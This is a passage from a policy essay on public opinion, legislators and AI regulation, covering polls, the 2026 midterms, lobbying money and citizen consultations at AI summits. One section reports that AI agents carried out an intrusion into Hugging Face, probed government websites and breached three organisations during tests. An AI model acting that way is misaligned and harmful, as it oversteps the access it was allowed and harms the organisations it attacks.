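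Independent checks are similarly popular under several different wordings. In Britain, 76% agreed with testing by independent experts in 2023, and 72% of Americans said the same in the 2025 Gallup survey. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent standards even when the question mentioned that they might slow development. No single figure is precise to within ten points, but only a very unusual question would find support below half.

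The reply has limits. People hold aims that conflict, such as slowing down and staying ahead of China, and somebody has to decide which comes first. Polling on each aim separately does not show which one people would put first. People also cannot apply an aim to frontier AI if they do not know what it is. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of those who want "AI" regulated may therefore be thinking of fraud or deepfakes, not of frontier developers.

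If the public cannot choose the instruments, it is unclear who should. In January 2026, 63% of American voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share Fox News found largely unchanged since 2023. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. They trust the industry even less, since 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust may be one reason independent testing is so popular, but a legislature still has to decide who counts as independent and who pays the testers.

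Legislators can therefore conclude from the polls that people want human control over important decisions and outside checks on developers. The polls don't help them decide whether a company should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, or whether federal rules should override stricter state ones. Politicians who claim public support for a particular answer to either question are overstating the evidence.

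It is also unclear whether better-informed people would want something different. Daily users of AI are about as worried as everyone else (48% and 50%), but they scored no better on the quiz, so the comparison is a poor test of whether knowledge changes people's views. Ipsos found in 2023 that people who said they knew at least a fair amount about AI were more likely to have an opinion on whether it would cause human extinction, but some thought it likely and others unlikely.

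## How public opinion affects what legislators can pass

Large majorities of Americans want AI developers to meet independent safety standards, but Congress has passed no law setting them. Legislators often fail to pass popular measures because they have time for only a few and voters rarely punish them for neglecting the rest. Political scientists have long studied which measures pass, using cases such as pollution, oil spills and company takeovers. Their theories make different predictions about AI, which can be roughly tested against the events of 2026.

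### Four accounts of attention and policy

John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that a law becomes likely when three things coincide: people in government recognise a problem, specialists have a proposal ready, and political conditions are favourable, for instance after a change of administration. This "policy window" soon closes. Public opinion has much more effect on which subjects legislators take up than on what they write in their bills. For AI, the theory predicts that an alarming incident will lead to a law only if somebody already has a workable bill and the people in power want one. A change of government could matter more than any change in voters' views of AI.

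Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that public attention seldom stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is serious and unsolved. Specialists know about it first. Then a crisis alarms the public, who are enthusiastic about solving the problem until they see what that would require. Interest declines, and the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (quoted in the policy scholar Matthew Cahn's account of the model). If Downs is right, support for slowing AI should soften once people notice the drawbacks, such as delayed medical discoveries. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of the theory and found that government organisations were most active during the peak of public concern or just after it. If AI follows that pattern, legislators who don't act while the public is alarmed may wait a long time before it is alarmed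 again.

Thomas Birkland studied such crises in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Such events help groups that want a new policy. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. It passed a law within seventeen months. Americans had seen the dead seabirds on television, and much of the bill already existed. An AI incident should therefore lead to a law fastest when it has visible victims and campaigners already have a remedy to propose.

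Legislators also write many rules when nobody is alarmed. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, examined the rules on hostile company takeovers. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely takes an interest in the rules, so political parties stay out of the issue and organised managers get what they want. The managers rely on skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, and much less on campaign donations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book's argument, adds that these tools lose their force once the public cares, as they did for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. A decade later, in *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, Culpepper found that populism had made politics noisier for business, but that quiet lobbying on obscure issues was thriving. His theory predicts that AI companies will have most influence over details few voters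 follow, such as what an auditor may see.

Downs and Culpepper together suggest a particular difficulty for frontier AI. Regulators usually settle the details of a law after it passes, when the public has turned to other issues but the companies are still lobbying.

### Measures that voters can picture

Voters may press hardest for measures they can picture, where there is a recognisable victim and an act that a law could stop. The table compares five AI measures, the last two of which concern frontier developers.

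| Measure | What a voter can picture | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on intimate deepfakes | A schoolgirl in a fake nude image | US federal law in May 2025; EU ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on firing by AI alone | A worker whom software dismisses | California's governor vetoed a bill in October 2025; an EU directive protects platform workers |
| Limits on data centres | A noisy building and a higher electricity bill | US voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026 |
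| Published safety frameworks | A long document | Laws in California and New York, none from Congress |
| Outside audits of developers | Someone checking the document | In a bill before Congress; absent from California's law |

Laws on deepfakes fit this idea well. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The US House passed it by 409 to 2. EU legislators treated two kinds of rule differently in a single act, postponing technical duties for high-risk AI systems while adding a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

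But hardly anyone defends the makers of such images, so legislators risked little by voting against them. Data centres are a better test because they have powerful supporters, including President Trump. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers, reports that 65% of 1,000 American adults polled in August 2026 opposed data centres in their own communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. The opposition was therefore mostly about the buildings and much less about frontier models.

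The ballot results were less uniform than the total suggests. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from local bans to rules on zoning and permits. The survey researchers describe an "outright ban" in Ohio, which seems to overstate the effect of these local measures. Voters decided these questions directly, so the results show what people will support, but not whether a legislature would have done the same.

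A bill about a problem the public can easily picture does not always become law. In 2025, California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Most people can easily picture being fired by software, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill as too broad. Two weeks earlier, he had signed SB 53, a law on AI safety frameworks that probably few Californians followed. The EU requires a human to make the decision to dismiss people who work through apps such as Uber's, but that rule came from a long negotiation over platform work.

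Differences in who opposed the two bills help explain Newsom's decisions. The vetoed bill would have made many ordinary businesses change how they manage staff, and their associations fought it. SB 53 applied to only a few developers, required little of the leading ones and had Anthropic's public support. A report Newsom had commissioned from academic experts also gave him a reasoned basis for signing it. In New York, the legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul quietly negotiated amendments that cut these to $1 million and $3 million before she signed the law.

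A measure that voters can picture is harder to oppose openly, though organised opponents can still defeat it. An obscure measure can pass if it does its opponents little harm, though they may weaken it before it passes. Even a modest framework bill can fail. Earlier in 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew one that would have required published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. He plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

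### From the July intrusions to the White House accord

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. Four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 700 agents took part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

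OpenAI and Anthropic acted before Congress did. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). At the end of the month Anthropic announced a several-week pause in some riskier training (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On 9 September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach that week (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

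Three days after OpenAI's request, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower and better supervised development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Trump disagreed, and by 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Two days later, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick way for them to do it. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, and by 25 September it had paused training of its latest models.

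On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The promise to hire an outside auditor goes beyond California's SB 53, which does not require one. Like the White House commitments of 2023, the accord sets no penalties for companies that break their promises.

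Five weeks before an election, the accord may have reduced the pressure for a law, because Republican candidates could say that the president had dealt with the problem. No published evidence shows that any member of Congress changed position as a result, and Congress was unlikely to pass a frontier AI bill in those weeks anyway.

Not every official action in these months was a response to the intrusions. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. But it had begun the investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a week after Hugging Face's announcement, but their draft dated from June.

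Kingdon's theory fits the events of the autumn fairly well. The problem was plain and a proposal existed, but the president opposed mandatory rules. Birkland's definition fits less well because the immediate victims were companies and no photograph showed the damage. This may be why the share of Americans who feared losing control of AI hardly changed. It is too early, though, to conclude that the incidents had no political effect. Congress took seventeen months to pass the oil spill law, and by early December fewer than five months had passed since the intrusions.

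### Whether AI decided the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given Democrats a mandate on AI. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

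Voters rank AI low when polls make them choose between issues. Cato Institute cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote, and a Gallup poll that put them tenth of eleven issues. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list. AI did somewhat better in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), where 44% of registered voters called it very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. That put AI eleventh of sixteen issues.

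Suppose 1% of voters, the smallest of these figures, put AI first, and all of them switched from the Republican to the Democratic candidate because of it. The Republican would have lost one point and the Democrat gained one, moving the margin by two points, which is enough to decide only a close race. Some people who put another issue first may also have switched over AI, so the shift could have been larger, but it is still unlikely to explain a majority of 86 seats.

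The exit polls point mainly to other causes. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Voters who thought the economy was bad chose Democrats, and most of the electorate disapproved of his tariffs and of military action against Iran. Even strong feelings about data centres did not always affect how people voted. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having one in their community and still voted Republican.

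There is some evidence of a smaller effect. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate to the Republican by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey measured voting intentions only once, so people who disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he supported them. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where many data centres are being built, on platforms that included tough positions on them. Democrats won in many other places too, so those positions may not explain the victories.

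Some winners had campaigned on frontier AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and create a federal AI agency. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and the cost of living. His victory shows that a Democrat could win with this platform in a very good year for Democrats, but not how many votes the platform gained him.

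### What campaign money bought

Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated the AI industry's campaign spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

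The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June, which Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, lost. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Either way, the side that spent more lost, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The primary is therefore weak evidence about whether supporting a frontier law loses a politician votes. It may still have frightened other legislators, who saw how much money a bill's author could attract.

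Both networks then avoided most competitive races. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by 29 October. Curi found that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to defend a Republican senator, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier.

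Democrats talked about technology much more than they had in earlier elections. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and state governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. The comparison calls for some caution because Tech Oversight campaigns for regulation and wants the new majority to feel obliged to deliver it. By the group's own account, the most common theme was the cost of living or corruption in Washington, and safety testing was at most a minor one.

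*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how industry donors lost badly overall. But Culpepper would not infer that the companies have lost their influence, since he thought donations mattered less than lobbying and expertise. Elections are among the most public settings in which a company could try to get its way. The companies will still be present when a committee drafts the definition of an audit, which gets much less public attention.

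### What the election changed in Congress

Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. Republicans and Democrats had introduced the bill in September, so the election result cannot have inspired it, though the result may have helped persuade some senators. The vote is the clearest case of Congress acting on something voters had complained about.

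For frontier AI, the change in control of Congress probably matters more than any message from voters about AI. Democrats will run the House from January, so Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let stricter state laws survive. Voters who were angry about prices may therefore have changed an AI bill without intending to. The new version would also require developers to disclose when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

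Democratic voters had already shown some interest in protecting state laws. In a poll for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes overriding those laws, 56% of Democrats wanted their leaders in Congress to fight attempts to do so. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported the result in December 2025. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, had taken no position at the time. Trahan proposed her change almost a year later, after the party had won a majority.

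Other new bills are easier for the public to picture than an audit. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence. But a bill with a memorable title risks leaving the harder questions to someone else, such as how to define superintelligence or when to shut a system down.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress after incidents. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, and public concern does little to settle that kind of dispute.

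### What legislators know and whom they ask

Surveys of national legislators' knowledge of frontier AI are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from local officials in the United States. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed these officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt poorly informed and underprepared to make decisions about AI. Most still supported government oversight, and Republican officials moved to majority support between the two surveys. These results can only suggest that politicians share some of the public's uncertainty, because local officials do not write laws on frontier developers and Congress has heard a great deal about AI since 2023.

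Legislators who feel uncertain depend on advice. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). The staff often misjudged what their constituents wanted, and those who relied more on business groups tended to be further off. The study did not cover AI, where the problem could easily be worse because the companies know most about their own models. The new caucus intends to draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services when something goes wrong. It will also need outside testers if it wants to check what a company tells it.

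An experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff suggests that a good example may get legislators' attention as effectively as a technical paper. They emailed thousands of American state legislators about AI policy, sending some a narrative and others expert information. Both increased clicks and interest in a webinar by about the same amount. These results measure curiosity, not how legislators would vote.

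Experiments that offer legislators data on their constituents' opinions have produced mixed results. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave a randomly chosen group of state representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to look at data on opinion in their districts, and only 11% did so. Those who looked were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

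The New Mexico legislators received a short answer about their own district just before a vote, whereas those in the later study had to look for data on many issues. This difference may explain the results. A national poll on AI resembles the second case, since a representative can't learn from it what the district thinks or how to vote on a clause about audits. Opposition to a local data centre is much more like the first. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building one nearby, while 8% like them for it.

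### Three explanations for the lack of a federal law

Many people who want stronger rules blame weak public understanding for the lack of them. Legislators fear losing votes over things that voters notice, and voters who have never heard of safety frameworks are unlikely to notice that no law requires them. The respondents who wrote about water and electricity bills in the August survey were not asking for model testing, and even American candidates who attacked the technology industry mostly talked about household costs. On this view, if the public understood the issue better, politicians would risk losing more votes by delaying legislation, including the British ministers who have put off their bill since 2024.

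California's legislature did not need voters to understand safety frameworks to require them. Legislatures often pass technical laws on banking or aviation that few voters could explain. British ministers delayed mainly because of investment and relations with Washington. Poor public understanding therefore better explains why the delay has done them so little political harm than why they chose it.

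A rival explanation is that the public is more willing to regulate AI than its leaders are, and that companies and competition with China hinder regulation. Large majorities have supported independent checks across several question wordings, while the White House has opposed state laws and offered a voluntary accord. Voters also seem less preoccupied with China than the president is. In the September AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than wanted it to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

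This explains the position in Washington better than the one in the states. A technology trade association counted 131 AI laws enacted by American states in 2025, out of 1,134 bills (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in 2026, but he signed it. The industry is also divided. Anthropic has backed campaigners for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI asked for compulsory rules while its president was funding campaigners for light ones. Companies can block a bill more easily when they agree with each other and with the US president, and disagreement with him over frontier AI has grown.

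Leaders and experts may shape public opinion more than they follow it. Gabriel Lenz argued in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's views on policy. Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in AI reversed after Trump took office and promoted the technology, as one would expect if they were following their parties. Companies and researchers also proposed safety frameworks before most voters had heard of them, so the public could at most approve of ideas that others had developed.

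Data centres are the best evidence against this view. Trump promoted them vigorously, but 52% of Republicans still opposed having one in their community. As the election approached, many Republican candidates moved away from his position and towards that of their voters. The leaders of the AI companies also had no obvious effect on opinion when they called for a slower pace. In late September, after Amodei's essay and Altman's reply, almost the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast as in February.

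People who live near a data centre or pay an electricity bill can compare what politicians say with their own experience. Few people can do that with frontier models, so party leaders probably have more freedom to shape opinion about them. Most Democrats and most Republicans now want strict regulation of AI. If Trump vetoes a Democratic FRONTIER Act in 2027, the dispute may erode some of that agreement.

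## Attempts to bring the public into the summits

Most people have never had a reason to study frontier models, and few can check what politicians and companies say about them. Governments and campaigners tried to consult the public more directly around three of the summits. More than 11,000 people took part in an online consultation before the Paris summit, and eleven people spent the week of the Bletchley summit learning about AI and writing recommendations. There is no good evidence that either group changed a summit text.

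### Polls, consultations and panels

A pollster tries to reach a representative sample and records what people think at that moment, though they may have thought very little about frontier AI. In an open consultation, anyone can send in a comment or a proposal. This is a good way to collect ideas the organisers had not thought of, but only people who hear about the consultation and care enough to answer will reply, so the organisers can learn little about everyone else by counting the replies.

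A *deliberative panel* is a group of citizens who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers typically invite many people at random, then choose among those who accept so that the panel matches the population in age, gender and other respects. The panel can suggest what people would think if they had time to learn about a subject, but it is a poor guide to what the public thinks now, because its members soon know more than the public does.

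Some organisers measure how participants' views change by asking the same questions before and after the discussions. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab did this with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how AI chatbots should behave when they give advice. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, added a control group, which helps to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. Their participants considered the use of AI in placing refugees, helping people into work and deciding on parole, and after learning more were on the whole more willing to let authorities use it for these purposes. This doesn't show what they would have thought about frontier models, since someone may accept software in a job centre and still want strict tests of the most capable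 systems.

A small panel is better at giving reasons for opinions than at showing which opinion most people hold. If 60% of the population favoured a rule, a panel of 11 people chosen purely at random would have a majority against it about one time in four. With 101 people, the chance would fall to about 2%.

The table compares the main attempts around the summits.

| Attempt | Who took part | What they were told | What they recommended | Who received it | Effect on the summit text |
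|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK events before Bletchley, 2023 | Hundreds of people, mostly from organisations | Talks, and late on a government paper on frontier risks | Many views, with no attempt at agreement | The UK government | Unclear |
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people chosen by lottery | Talks and debates at public events in London | Seven recommendations | Conferences and other public audiences | None; the text was already out |
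| Online consultation before Paris, 2024 | 11,661 people who chose to take part | Little beyond the question | 15 popular ideas | The summit's working groups | Similar themes, no clear influence |
| Expert consultation before Paris, 2024 | Over 200 experts | They drew on their own knowledge | Five priorities | The same working groups | Similar themes, no clear influence |
| New Delhi exhibition, 2026 | About 600,000 visitors | Exhibits and talks | Nothing as a group | Nobody | None; the text was nearly final |

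### Two attempts around Bletchley

The British government held 24 events before its summit, with partners such as the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's summary of these events, describes them as part of an "ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". But the participants it describes came mainly from companies, universities, charities and the media, and some of them pointed out that the government also needed to hear from the public.

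Participants broadly agreed with the summit's focus on frontier risks, and also raised bias, deepfakes and jobs. Officials included both widely shared opinions and ones that only one person might have expressed, so it is impossible to tell how many people held each view. They warned readers not to take any of the opinions as a consensus.

One suggestion did match an outcome of the summit. The summary calls for a single assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI risks and adds that the UK would be well placed to lead it. Two days later, governments backed the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio now chairs. This match is weak evidence of influence because the UK government wrote the summary and published it on the eve of the summit. By then it had probably already planned the report, and it could easily have picked out the comments that supported its plan.

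The People's Panel on AI was closer to a deliberative panel. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, organised it alongside the summit. The Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, selected the 11 members to reflect the country's diversity, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*. The members followed the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London that week, where speakers discussed how to define AI safety, evaluate models and prevent AI from widening inequality. They did not attend the summit.

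The panel's seven recommendations included a global body to govern AI, a stronger role for citizens in British AI policy, training for workers and a continuing national conversation. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* dates the recommendations to the end of the week. Governments had already published the Bletchley Declaration on the Wednesday, so the recommendations could not have influenced it.

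The organisers' views may have influenced the panel. Connected by Data had also helped to coordinate the open letter to Rishi Sunak about the people left out of the summit, and the panel likewise asked for more public involvement. The panel's discussions began with the AI already in phones, smart speakers and job application sites, which is a sensible way to teach beginners but also directs attention to everyday harms rather than frontier models. This does not show that the members were told what to think, and many people with no connection to the group would also want a say.

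The recommendations later reached audiences that were already interested. The organisers prepared a two-page brief for a techUK conference, and panel members joined discussions about AI in education, including one at a school in Truro, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel bulletin* (2024). The government had a more conventional idea of participation. When asked about involving the public, a minister cited more than 400 responses to a survey on the national AI strategy and a similar number to the consultation on AI regulation, according to City AM's opinion article *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be*.

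In 2026 a group of experts asked the British government for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, with members chosen by lottery, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The People's Panel had wanted something similar three years earlier, which suggests that ministers had not acted on that part of its advice.

### The consultations before Paris

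France allowed much more time. From 16 September to 4 November 2024, people could submit proposals online and vote on other people's. They were asked the question that is also the title of the organisers' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes, about ten each, and submitted 575 proposals, of which the organisers accepted 502.

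The organisers grouped similar proposals into ideas. They counted a proposal as popular if more than 63% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 55% were in favour and more than 20% against. Popular ideas included keeping AI under human control, limiting it to certain sectors and strengthening the law. Participants disagreed about using AI to guide public policy and about stopping its use altogether. The question was about how to shape AI, not whether to use it, which may have affected these results.

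Some participants proposed reports on AI like those of the UN's climate panel. The scientific report begun at Bletchley was already very similar, so these participants may never have heard of it.

The organisers described the exercise as global but compared participants' age and gender with figures for the French population. Participants were not selected to represent the population of the world or of France, so their votes cannot show what either population thinks.

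The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran a separate consultation of more than 200 experts from universities, charities, unions and scientific organisations. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists the five resulting priorities. The table compares the main requests with the final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada.

| Request | What the Paris statement contains |
|---|---|
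| An international scientific panel on AI risks | Support for a UN scientific panel |
| New ways for civil society and poorer countries to take part | Support for inclusive dialogue, but no new procedure |
| A report card on companies' commitments, and thresholds for oversight | A mention of earlier voluntary commitments; no report card or thresholds |
| A global education initiative and a task force on jobs | A network of observatories on AI and work |
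| Mandatory efficiency standards for models | A discussion of energy use, but no standards |
| An initiative and a charter for public-interest AI | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI |

The resemblance is strongest where governments already had plans. In September 2024, six days after the online consultation opened, they agreed to create the UN panel. Public-interest AI and the future of work were already on France's agenda. The requests that would have pressured companies, such as the report card and the efficiency standards, are missing. The Future of Life Institute grades companies much as the experts proposed, but it is a private organisation.

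It is also unclear how much of this the public asked for. The organisers' joint announcement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, attributes the five priorities to "the consultation", although the organisers had run two. A "GreenAI Leaderboard" sounds more like an expert's proposal than a popular demand. The announcement lists the insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the non-profit Fathom as supporters of the citizen consultation. Nothing suggests that these supporters altered the results, but participants had no say in how the organisers turned their ideas into requests.

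Timing was less of a problem than at Bletchley. The organisers presented the results in Paris on 9 December, five weeks before EU officials first saw a draft of the statement. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and was glad that they were "calling us to action". She did not say, at least in the announcement, which proposals France would accept or why it would reject others.

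Many of the organisations that might have pressed her for an answer were not at the official event. Access Now, a digital rights group, complained in its statement *AI Action Summit* that the hosts invited only a few civil society organisations and gave most of the attention to technology companies. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) also found limited opportunities for outsiders. The consultation's results did give campaigners material for later work, including a follow-up survey by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) about risk thresholds, companies' commitments and the place of civil society.

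### Attendance in New Delhi

The crowd in New Delhi was far larger than any earlier group. According to NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a blog post from the Indian government's e-governance division, about 600,000 people attended and live streams had over 900,000 views. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Witnessed Extensive Participation of Public* (2026) put the attendance figure in its headline.

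Most of these people were visiting an exhibition. On 20 February, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 500,000 visitors had enjoyed "this exhibition" (News On AIR, *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success*, 2026). He had earlier put the number at over 250,000 by the second day, most of them under 30 (Mukesh, *Over 2.5 Lakh At AI Summit In Delhi On Day 2*, 2026). For many young people it may have been a rare chance to try new products and question the engineers who made them, which has some value in a country where the government wants more people to use AI.

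Attending the exhibition did not give the public influence over the declaration. To influence a text, people need to give their views to someone who can change it while there is still time. The declaration's wording was already almost final when the exhibition opened. Even if all 600,000 visitors had wanted a paragraph on frontier safety, the negotiators would not have learned that from their attendance.

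India also asked for written ideas in advance. MyGov, the government's platform for public participation, invited citizens, students, researchers and companies to help shape the summit's themes and "key deliverables". This was a more serious offer than an exhibition ticket because it came early enough that the ideas could influence the summit. But to know whether the government kept its offer, contributors would need to see which ideas it had received and what it had done with them. Seven working groups worked on the deliverables, and their results opened the third day of the summit, according to Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026).

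### Whether participation is worth the effort

Supporters' first argument is about legitimacy. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies warns that efforts to govern AI without the people it affects will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*. A consultation could make that feeling worse if its results are not used, even as the host publicises how many people took part.

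A second argument is that panels produce better-informed opinions than polls do. The experiment by Arnesen and colleagues supports this, since their participants changed their views after learning about particular cases. The reasons for these changes may be more useful to a legislator than their size, because they show which facts and safeguards matter to people.

Panels can also give politicians something to cite, but only if the recommendation is specific. An Irish citizens' jury on AI in health care proposed an independent commissioner who would inform the public, advise on health data and handle complaints (*Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, The Irish Times, 2025). An Irish minister can accept or reject that proposal, but it is much harder to say who should respond to a call for a global governing body, or when they have failed to respond.

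The record of the summits weakens critics' objection that panels are too small, because the 11,661 people in the Paris consultation had no more visible effect than the 11 in London. A more serious objection is that organisers control the process by choosing the speakers, the question and the summary. They can reduce this problem by letting people with opposing views approve the evidence and participants write the final recommendations.

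The lack of any duty to respond to the recommendations best explains what happened to them. In Ireland, by contrast, the government had to respond to each recommendation of the 2016–18 Citizens' Assembly, and parliament had agreed in advance to send the assembly's report to a committee. The assembly, which had 99 members and a chair, recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and a referendum followed in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron made a looser promise to a climate convention of 150 citizens, saying he would pass on their proposals "without filter". The government then weakened many of the proposals, but the members could at least publicly hold him to his promise.

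No summit host has made even the French promise, which would be harder to keep at a summit because about ninety governments have to agree on the text. A host can still promise to circulate a panel's recommendations with the first draft and to publish its reasons for leaving any of them out. A panel could instead address its own national parliament, which is better placed than a summit to answer a question about testing frontier models.

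### The United Nations and Geneva

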